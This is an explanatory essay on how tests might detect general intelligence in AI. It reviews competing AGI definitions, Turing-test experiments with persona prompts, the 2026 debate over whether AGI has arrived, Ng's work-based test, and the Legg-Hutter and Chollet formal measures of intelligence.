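# Benchmarks for Detecting General Intelligence in AI, and the Case for Caution in Using Them

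## What would a test for the onset of general intelligence have to detect?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with broad ability comparable to a human's, as opposed to AI that does one thing well, such as playing chess. Researchers have proposed many tests to show when a system has reached AGI. Most are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems with one another or with humans.

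OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The benchmark most often cited for the claim is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles. The organization behind it, ARC Prize, had measured a near-perfect score in one of its two test setups, but wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that "we are not claiming that it is AGI." The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that Brockman had specified no definition, test or threshold. This omission matters because the definitions in use measure different things.

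### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about the arms races that new manufacturing technology might set off. Gubrud used it for AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed," can reason with general knowledge, and could do almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

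The people who popularized the term had not come across Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI." He thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence." *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, puts this in 2001. The obvious alternative was "strong AI," but Goertzel disliked calling everything else weak, and philosophers already used the phrase for a claim about whether machines have minds.

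The book also changed the definition of AGI. Gubrud's was mostly about replacing people in their work, while the book's required a system to solve a variety of problems in different contexts and to learn to solve new ones it had no information about when it was built. Both definitions are still in use, and much of the current debate is between their supporters.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the term "artificial general intelligence" appealed to researchers who thought projects like the chess computer Deep Blue had narrowed their field (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*). Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone else's research. Later, as robots continued to struggle with laundry and doorknobs, common definitions dropped physical tasks and covered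 what a person can do at a computer.

### Four definitions and one imaginary clerk

OpenAI's 2018 Charter uses paid work as its measure, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) compares the Astra announcement with that standard.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) rates AI systems on performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it does that well. Performance runs from Emerging (about the level of an unskilled person) through Competent (at least the median skilled adult), Expert (the 90th percentile) and Exceptional (the 99th) to Superhuman. A system is general at a given level if it reaches that level on most of a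 wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper classes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT and its rivals, as of September 2023, as general but only Emerging.

François Chollet, who designed the first ARC puzzles, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much it practiced and how far it had to generalize. He doesn't define it as skill itself because enough practice can produce high skill at anything. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the idea as the speed of learning a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning needed. ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human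 can, as efficiently as a human.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require an AI to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide human cognition into ten equally weighted areas and count only a score of 100% as AGI. They say that they are defining human-level AI and that their score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

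Suppose a company has trained an AI clerk on the complete records of several thousand occupations. Without supervision, it keeps the books, drafts contracts and writes software better than the staff did. But it retains no memories from one day to the next, and it needs ten thousand rounds to play a newly invented card game as well as a person does after twenty.

If those occupations make up most of the valuable work in the economy, the clerk is an AGI by OpenAI's definition. It is far from one by Chollet's, since it learns five hundred times less efficiently than a person. It also fails on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, where its lack of long-term memory alone limits it to at most 90%. Its place among the Levels is unclear. It may be Expert or better at most tasks, but Morris and colleagues include learning new skills in their description of a general system, and they leave open whether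 any particular task is required. A fast learner that had never trained for a job would get roughly the opposite results.

Whether a current system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) considers the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and tests it against several families of definition. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. The Levels, the human test batteries and Chollet's measure did not, and the result under the economic definition was undetermined without evidence that AI was replacing labor. One person did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may be out of date. The more durable point is that the Levels, the test batteries and Chollet's measure are "not three estimates of one quantity,"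 so better data on any one of them will not make the others agree with it.

### A line or a slope

Onset means the point or period when AI systems first become generally intelligent under a stated definition. The kind of test to build depends heavily on whether onset is a point or a period.

Some definitions set a threshold. For Hendrycks and colleagues, a system at 99% is not yet an AGI. OpenAI's "most" suggests a threshold somewhere above half of all valuable work. A test for crossing a threshold has to be accurate mainly near it. Suppose the threshold is 50% of valuable work, the best systems gain ten percentage points a year, and the test has a margin of error of five points either way. Then for about a year, while the true figure climbs from 45% to 55%, the test cannot show whether AI has crossed the threshold. Such errors are hard to avoid because, as Burnell and colleagues warn, generative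 AI systems can give wildly different results when they repeat the same task, especially one with many steps.

A threshold also makes it easier to show that a system is not an AGI than to show that it is. According to Morris and colleagues, a tester can rule out AGI at some level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. To qualify, the system has to pass most of a very broad benchmark, including tasks that the testers add later, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do. They expect the pass mark to be very high but probably short of 100%, since individual people have gaps too. Allowing gaps is hard to reconcile with the first rule, because a few failures would then not be enough to rule out AGI. They leave the question of how many would be enough to future research.

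Others see the onset as gradual. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time." Brockman called it a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the Astra briefing, as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Morris and colleagues chose levels for a similar reason, modeling them on the standard levels of driving automation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grade generality as well. They object, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarizes, that the Levels classify systems only as narrow or general, and they propose five steps based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered.

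On that view, general intelligence has no moment of onset, so a test should measure how much of it a system has. The test has to measure the same quantity year after year, and it needs enough room at the top of its scale that systems don't reach the maximum score just when the results become interesting. Such a test can't supply a date of onset, so if a law or contract needs one, someone has to choose a threshold score and justify it.

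People have set very different thresholds for general intelligence. Morris and colleagues place several definitions on their own scale. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the day were already AGI, which corresponds to Emerging. Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, fits Competent. OpenAI's fits Exceptional, three levels above Emerging. Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, told IEEE Spectrum that she had sat on a panel where one speaker thought AGI might never happen and another thought it already had.

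Gradual progress toward general intelligence could still be fast. Morris and colleagues expect that progress between levels may be uneven, and that a system that gains the ability to learn new skills may reach the next level sooner. Someone who tests only once a year could miss most of this progress as it happens.

### If there is no such thing

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." Different problems require different abilities, and she thinks these abilities can work against each other. Young children's minds change fast, which makes them quick, flexible learners but poor long-term planners. She thinks similar limits apply to machines, and regards AGI as little more than a good marketing slogan.

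An obvious candidate is *g*, the common factor that many psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, disputes that explanation. He regards IQ tests as snapshots of what a culture currently values and teaches. He argues that passing calculus, which was out of reach for people a few centuries ago, does not make today's high schoolers more intelligent than their ancestors. The correlation itself is well established in people, but it may not hold for machines. AlphaFold, for example, beats every scientist at its one task but has no other abilities.

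Even if Gopnik is right, a tester can still measure how many human tasks on a stated list a system can do and how well, how quickly it learns a new one, and whether it can replace a person in a particular job. Goertzel, who popularized the term, concedes that no real intelligence is totally general and claims only that some are more general than others. Chollet accepts the same limit by defining intelligence relative to a range of tasks.

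Good results on forty tasks are evidence about a forty-first only if some shared ability explains them. Without one, a tester has to test every area anyone wants to make a claim about, and a single total score becomes an average of unrelated things. Gopnik's objection would apply much less to a profile that gives a separate result for each ability.

### The terms of measurement

On a benchmark of 200 logic puzzles worth one point each, a score of 140 is hard to interpret without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same tasks. If a sample of the general public averages 120 and a class of logic students averages 170, the system is above human level compared with the public but below it compared with the students. Real tests also use different groups. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary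 education. Morris and colleagues count only adults who already have the skill in question. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among players who completed each level, which excludes those who did not.

A held-out set is a group of test items that the makers keep from the public and from developers. This helps prevent contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data. The makers of the logic test might publish 100 puzzles for practice and keep the other 100 secret. If a web forum posts the answers to 30 puzzles and a model trains on the forum, 30 of its points may come from memory. Contamination is hard to rule out once it is suspected. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to the problems while developing its o3 model, which then solved more than a quarter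 of them. Science News, in *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, suggested that this access may partly explain the score. Access does not prove that the model trained on the problems, but outsiders had no way to check.

A benchmark is saturated when top systems score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them or show the limits of their ability. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, so a much better model could gain only two more percentage points.

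The harness is the software around a model that sets its tools, its memory between steps and the form of its inputs. Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning. Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system, including the harness. They admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

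Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The original ARC puzzles show colored squares on a grid and are meant to test flexible reasoning. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, told Science News that the puzzles might only assess how well a model recognizes images.

Weak construct validity can lead to false alarms or missed detections. In a false alarm, people take a result as evidence of general intelligence when the system lacks it. This happens on a small scale when a model passes the bar exam, an observer concludes that it can do a lawyer's work, and it then invents material in a legal brief. In a missed detection, people take a result as evidence that a system lacks general intelligence when it has it. Hernández-Orallo's remark about images includes a small-scale example. Earlier language models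 could solve puzzles much like ARC's with high accuracy when someone described the grids in text. A tester who showed those models only the pictures would have blamed the failure on their reasoning.

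## Does passing the Turing test show general intelligence?

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing published "Computing Machinery and Intelligence," which replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game for three players. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) sets out his rules. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman who are out of sight and known only as X and Y. The man tries to pass as the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In what people now call the Turing test, the machine poses as a human and competes with a real one.

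Turing thought that a machine that did well at this game could think. His argument depended on the range of questions an interrogator could ask. A typed conversation can cover chess, poetry, arithmetic or almost anything else, so it would soon expose a machine with only one narrow skill. And if people couldn't tell the machine from the human, he saw no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. He did not write about *general* intelligence, though. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran noted that the word "intelligence" appears only once in Turing's paper after the title.

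Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. Many people have used this as the pass mark. In 2014 the organizers of one contest announced on that basis that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed. Its developers had presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more forgiving of its limited conversation. Temtsin and colleagues argue that the 70% figure was a forecast and that Turing's real standard was the comparison with the game played by a man and a woman.

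### The 2025 experiment

Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, revived the debate with *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They reported that interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added a longer run of the experiment.

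Each game had one interrogator and two witnesses, a person and an AI system. The interrogator typed to both at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. Software delayed the AI's messages according to their length, so that speed would not give it away. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight games, four as interrogator and four as witness, for a total of 1,023 games. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes, with eight messages in each conversation, enough for about four questions and four answers.

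Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with two prompts each. In the plain prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it some background, such as recent news. In the persona prompt, they also told it to act as an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. For comparison, they included GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with the plain prompt, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. ELIZA served as a check on the interrogators, who were probably guessing if they could not spot even ELIZA.

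The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the AI system as the human.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, plain | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its rate is not significantly below 50%, the rate random guessing would give. Both models passed in both groups with the persona, but with the plain prompt they passed among the Prolific workers and failed among the undergraduates.

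GPT-4.5's 73% is strange because it means that interrogators judged the machine to be the human more often than they chose the real person. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) had criticized an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, arguing that a machine should never outperform people at this game and that such a result points to a faulty setup. Jones and Bergen reply that some people also come across as more human than others. An interrogator compares each witness with their own expectations of how humans and machines behave, and GPT-4.5 matched the expectations for a human better than most of the real humans did. It was still distinguishable from a person in the strict sense, because an interrogator who reversed every verdict would have identified the machine 73% of the time.

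### What the interrogators were judging

The persona prompt doubled the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human, from 36% to 73%. It did not make the model any better at reasoning, so a test of general intelligence should have given about the same score both times. GPT-4o also did no better than ELIZA, even though it can summarize a contract or debug a program and ELIZA can do neither.

Jones and Bergen do not think that the need for a persona undermines the pass. Every AI system needs some instructions, and a language model without any would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. They add that slang alone can't explain the result, since a model has to seem more human than half of the real people it plays against. This is a reasonable defense of the claim that the models passed, but it does less to show that they passed because of intelligence. The human witnesses had no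 coaching, and Jones and Bergen concede that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

The interrogators' questions weaken Turing's argument more, because it relied on interrogators using their freedom to ask about anything. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they mostly cited the witness's style of writing and the flow of the conversation. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. One of the more accurate reasons for calling a witness human was that the witness didn't know something, so a model could lose by knowing too much. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explained that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and said the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

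On this evidence, the Turing test has poor construct validity as a test of general intelligence. A system that lacks some abilities can pass if it has a good persona, while a brilliant system would fail if it wrote like an encyclopedia.

### Longer and stricter versions

Five minutes is short, and several researchers have asked whether the models would pass a harder test. Jones and Bergen ran a 15-minute version with 205 Prolific workers and 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%, so both language models passed. GPT-5's rate was lower than GPT-4.5's, but they are different models, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of time. Llama is a fairer comparison, and its rate among Prolific workers fell from 65% to 56%, a drop small enough to be chance.

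Temtsin and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They ran 37 games at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand with no time limit, and the interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of them. They suggest that short time limits may explain why other researchers' models passed. But their games lasted about 14 minutes on average, slightly less than Jones and Bergen's longer version, and they found no significant effect of duration on accuracy, although with only one wrong verdict in the computer games, they had little chance of finding an effect there. The model and the prompt are more likely explanations. GPT-4-Turbo was older than GPT-4.5, and the prompt told it to answer in formal language, almost the reverse of the slangy persona.

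Most usefully, they also ran the baseline Turing asked for, 37 games in which a man imitated a woman. The interrogators were right in 16 of them, or 43%. By Turing's standard, a machine passes if interrogators are right no more often against it than against the men. In Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, the interrogators were right 41% of the time against GPT-5 and 44% against Llama, so both models did about as well as the men. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people in different countries.

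Incentives and format can also matter. Rahimov and colleagues gave a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, a humanlike persona. In a two-minute chat with a single partner, 18 of 41 people recognized it as an AI. In a five-minute version that added a human for comparison and a bonus for a correct answer, 22 of 31 did. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear which of them helped. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), a group-chat variant, people mistook discussions written entirely by language models for human ones 39% of the time, and the length of the discussion made no significant difference.

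None of these experiments gave interrogators days to decide or used experts in spotting AI, so a stricter test might still catch models that pass a fifteen-minute one. But it would mostly give better evidence of how long a machine can impersonate a person.

### The argument that AGI has already arrived

In February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the experiment) argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. As part of a much broader argument, their paper, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), opens by presenting GPT-4.5's 73% score as a sign that machines now have the flexible competence Turing had in mind. Conffab (2026) reprints the opening under the same title.

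They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They require both breadth (ability in areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they do not require a general intelligence to be perfect or master every field, since no individual person does. Nor do they require it to work the way a human brain works or to surpass humans. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think that people can recognize clear cases without one, such as that a human has general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

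Some researchers sort the evidence for general intelligence into three levels. The lowest, which they name after the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent creative work. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They conclude that the best language models have reached the first two levels, and they do not require the third because hardly any people reach it.

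The step from this evidence to intelligence is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for what has been observed. We judge that other people understand by listening to them talk and watching them solve problems, without looking inside their heads. A single exam result might have some other explanation, such as leaked answers, but such explanations become less plausible when a system does well in a dozen unrelated fields. Chen and colleagues think that consistency requires us to treat machines the same way, and say that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

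Chen and colleagues answer ten objections. One is that language models are "stochastic parrots," which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding and so must fail at new problems. They reply that proponents of this theory have to narrow it each time a model succeeds at a task it was supposed to fail. Another objection is that language models lack an internal model of the world. They answer that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, such as what would happen to a tower of blocks if someone removed the bottom one, or glued it in place first.

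A third objection is that models have no goals of their own and act only when someone gives them a task. Chen and colleagues argue that the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source of accurate answers that speaks only when asked, would likewise be intelligent without any initiative. Critics also point out that children learn from far fewer examples than language models do. The reply is that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took one year.

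The chess reply is the least convincing of these. The two masters are equally good at chess, but most people would say that the one who learned faster had more talent for it. Chollet thinks a test of intelligence should measure exactly this difference between one year and ten. Chen and colleagues have chosen a different definition without refuting his, and under theirs even the slow-learning AI clerk could be generally intelligent.

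Their definition of general intelligence also has problems. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, points out that they define it by the tasks humans can do, then dismiss the demand for bodily skills as a bias toward humans. He argues that a disembodied alien might well be intelligent and still not meet their definition. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post from the same month, says that they slip from talking about general intelligence to using the term AGI, which already had several other meanings. Their conclusion that AGI has arrived therefore holds under their definition, but gives little reason to think it has arrived under OpenAI's or ARC Prize's.

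### Are people and models comparable?

The argument depends most on the demand to treat machines and people alike. Weaker evidence is enough for people, though, because their abilities tend to come together. Someone who passes the bar exam can almost certainly also remember yesterday's meeting and learn a new board game in an evening. The same may not be true of language models, so researchers have to test a model's memory and quick learning directly.

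Tim Maudlin, a philosopher, makes a similar point in his comment at Daily Nous. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple is real, but a glance is no longer enough if the shopper learns that many people have been working hard to make convincing fakes. Likewise, it matters that engineers built language models to produce humanlike text. Maudlin also uses an old thought experiment about a giant table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation. The table would pass any typed test without being intelligent, so intelligence can't consist of producing correct outputs.

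The lookup table would be larger than the visible universe, as Maudlin accepts. The example works as an objection to *defining* intelligence by behavior. It is a weaker objection to inferring intelligence as the best explanation of behavior, because nobody could build such a table, so it can't explain how an actual model behaves. Smaller amounts of memorization can explain some of a model's behavior, which is a reason to use questions the model has not seen.

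Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. Chen and colleagues treat people and models as black boxes that we judge by their outputs, but he thinks only people fit that description. We don't fully know how the human mind produces behavior, so we have to explain that behavior by intelligence. By contrast, engineers designed language models, and we know that they work by predicting the next token (roughly, the next word or piece of a word). He argues that this mechanism is enough to explain their behavior without adding intelligence. In his view, to establish AGI, someone would have to find behavior that the mechanism cannot fully explain.

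No computer program could ever meet that standard, because everything a program does follows from its code, data and inputs. Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but if it ran on a computer, his test could not detect it. The same argument would also imply that people are not intelligent. If neuroscientists one day explained all human behavior in terms of firing neurons, nobody would conclude that humans had stopped being intelligent. A system can be intelligent even if its mechanism is fully explained. "It predicts the next token" also explains very little about how a model solves a particular problem. As Leon Bergen told Johnson, researchers lack a detailed account of how these abilities emerged.

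### Does success on tests add up to general intelligence?

A longer reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, appeared in the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models. In it, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that success on benchmarks, even many of them, does not entail general intelligence. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills, and developers often train on similar material, so a system can do well on the test and badly in situations that differ only a little. Marcus and his coauthors think Chen and colleagues have mistaken an increasingly good approximation of intelligence for intelligence itself.

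The critics are right that passing the Turing test does not entail general intelligence. But Chen and colleagues claimed only that the evidence accumulates, and evidence can support a conclusion well without entailing it. The critics therefore need to show that the evidence is misleading, and their best attempt is an experiment on judging news sources. Language models and people often gave sources the same final reliability ratings. A tester who recorded only those ratings would have missed that, when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident ratings.

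Quattrociocchi and colleagues take the experiment as proof that behavior is a poor guide to the process behind it. It could equally be an argument for recording more behavior, since testers can measure confidence and the difference appeared as soon as the researchers did so.

Their history is less reliable. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, and that others later redefined it in terms of economically useful work. But Gubrud's 1997 definition was already mostly about replacing people in their work. They also cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That definition is about what an agent achieves, so it does not support the demand to look at underlying mechanisms.

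They also cite economic evidence, including the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. That estimate is about how much businesses will gain from AI, which depends on costs, regulation and habit as well as ability. A generally intelligent system would have the same small effect if few companies adopted it. They also say the models of the time struggled with long tasks and relied on people to set up and correct their work. These limitations are worth testing for, but the tests need to use current models.

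### Ng's replacement for the chat

Both sides would learn more from a test in which the system has to do something new for a long time. In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed such a test, the Turing-AGI Test, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. The test subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call center operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human would.

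This test avoids several faults of the chat version. The AI doesn't have to deceive anyone, so slang and typing errors no longer help. Ng notes that simulated typing errors helped chatbots in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest that ended in 2019. A system also can't lose by knowing too much. The judge can choose what to test, as Turing's interrogator could, and doesn't reveal the job in advance, so developers can't tune a model to it as they can to a published benchmark. The training period tests learning directly. The imaginary clerk would arrive on the second morning with no memory of the first day's training, but it could save notes on the computer, and the judge would see whether they were enough.

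Ng is less clear about what a pass would prove. He describes one work task, and success at one job shows little about generality. Suppose a system can do half of the jobs that a person can do remotely, and the judge picks from those jobs at random. The system would pass a single trial half the time but pass five in a row only about 3% of the time. Five passes would therefore be fairly good evidence that it can do more than half of those jobs. A judge who chose the jobs by hand could make the test much harder or easier.

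Letting judges choose the tasks also makes results difficult to compare. If one judge sets a week of bookkeeping in 2026 and another sets a week of negotiating in 2027, a pass followed by a failure would not mean that AI had become worse. Ng expects current systems to fall short of what the public means by AGI, and he would welcome a contest that they all failed, because it would reduce the hype. Such a failure would be informative only if the organizers also gave skilled people the same week of work and checked that they passed.

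## Can a test measure the ability to learn instead of stored skill?

Ng's proposed test includes a training period because a system can have many skills and still be unable to learn an unfamiliar job. Researchers have tried to express the ability to learn as a formula in two theories, from 2007 and 2019. The later theory led to the ARC puzzles, the best-known attempt to test this ability.

### Adding up every possible environment

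*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns that definition into a formula. An environment can be a maze, a card game or anything else in which actions have consequences. At each step the agent picks an action and receives an observation and a reward from 0 to 1. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. One head is the best guess if the coins are fair, but if they are heavily biased, an agent that learns will notice and change its guess.

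Legg and Hutter call the overall score universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is one environment. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate, as long as the total reward in it never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
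- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a short program can print them. A long random string usually has high complexity because no much shorter program can print it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment with a complexity of 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a complexity of 20 has a weight of about one in a million.

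There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, even though a complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

The formula ranks simple cases sensibly. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it succeeds only at chess, a complex environment to which the formula gives a tiny weight, and fails almost everywhere else. A crude program that records which actions were rewarded gets a higher score. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the best expected reward.

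### Attempts to approximate the score

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly. To find K(μ), a tester would have to run short programs to see which of them describe the environment, but some programs never stop, and no general method can tell which programs will stop. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) attributes the measure's incomputability to this halting problem and looks to games for a more practical set of environments.

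Legg and Hutter present their formula as a definition, not a test. To build a test, they suggest replacing K with a measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length, which excludes programs that never stop. Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure in his C-Test, a set of letter sequences of known complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j (followed by m) has a complexity of 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x (followed by g) has a complexity of 12. Legg and Hutter mainly criticize the C-Test for leaving out exploration, since the test-taker only predicts and never acts.

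In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness avoided calculating complexity by generating programs at random and using each one as an environment. Short programs come up more often by chance, so simple environments count for more. The programs were in BF, a minimal language with eight commands, and the researchers discarded any that ran too long. Most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs. An agent that acted at random scored zero, and agents with more elaborate learning methods scored higher. The ranking also depended on how much practice the test allowed. The most sophisticated agent, an approximation of AIXI, came first when each trial lasted 100,000 turns but lost its lead in shorter trials because it was slow to learn.

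The score can also depend on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be extreme. Suppose an agent only presses a left button. A tester can design a language in which the shortest programs describe environments that permanently stop giving rewards after any other move. The agent then scores close to the maximum. With an unfavorable choice of language, AIXI itself can score close to the minimum. Legg and Veness expected a simple, natural language to cause fewer problems. Minor changes to the language they used made little difference, but they tested only that one language.

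*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity below 100 bits, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. This is less damaging than it sounds, because a program of roughly 100 bits has 30 symbols in Legg and Veness's version of BF, and many environments of that length seemed incomprehensible to them.

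A more practical problem in detecting human-level AI is that nobody knows how people would score. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not do much better than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialized for human senses. Legg and Veness describe a related test in which people did no better than a simple learning algorithm in small, randomly generated environments. If a simple algorithm can match people on a test, a human-level score on it is poor evidence of general intelligence.

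### Skill for sale

Chollet (2019) describes two ways developers can increase a system's skill without making it more intelligent. They can build in prior knowledge, as when a programmer writes a perfect tic-tac-toe strategy into a program so that it has nothing to learn. They can also train the system on large amounts of data. OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2, one of his examples, trained for the equivalent of about 45,000 years. With enough examples, even a program that only looks up the most similar stored case can do well, as long as new cases resemble the old ones.

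His measure therefore divides what a system achieves by what it was given. In simplified form:

intelligence = the average over a range of tasks of (skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the part of the solution that the system had before it started the task. Experience is the relevant new information it received while learning. Generalization difficulty is the part of the solution that training doesn't supply. It is zero if the simplest strategy that works in training also works in the test, and high if the test requires something quite different. If two systems reach the same skill at the same task, but priors and experience add up to 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other, the first counts as four times as intelligent on that task.

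The full formula also weights tasks by their importance and allows for different courses of training. Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet defines his terms using the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute his measure exactly either.

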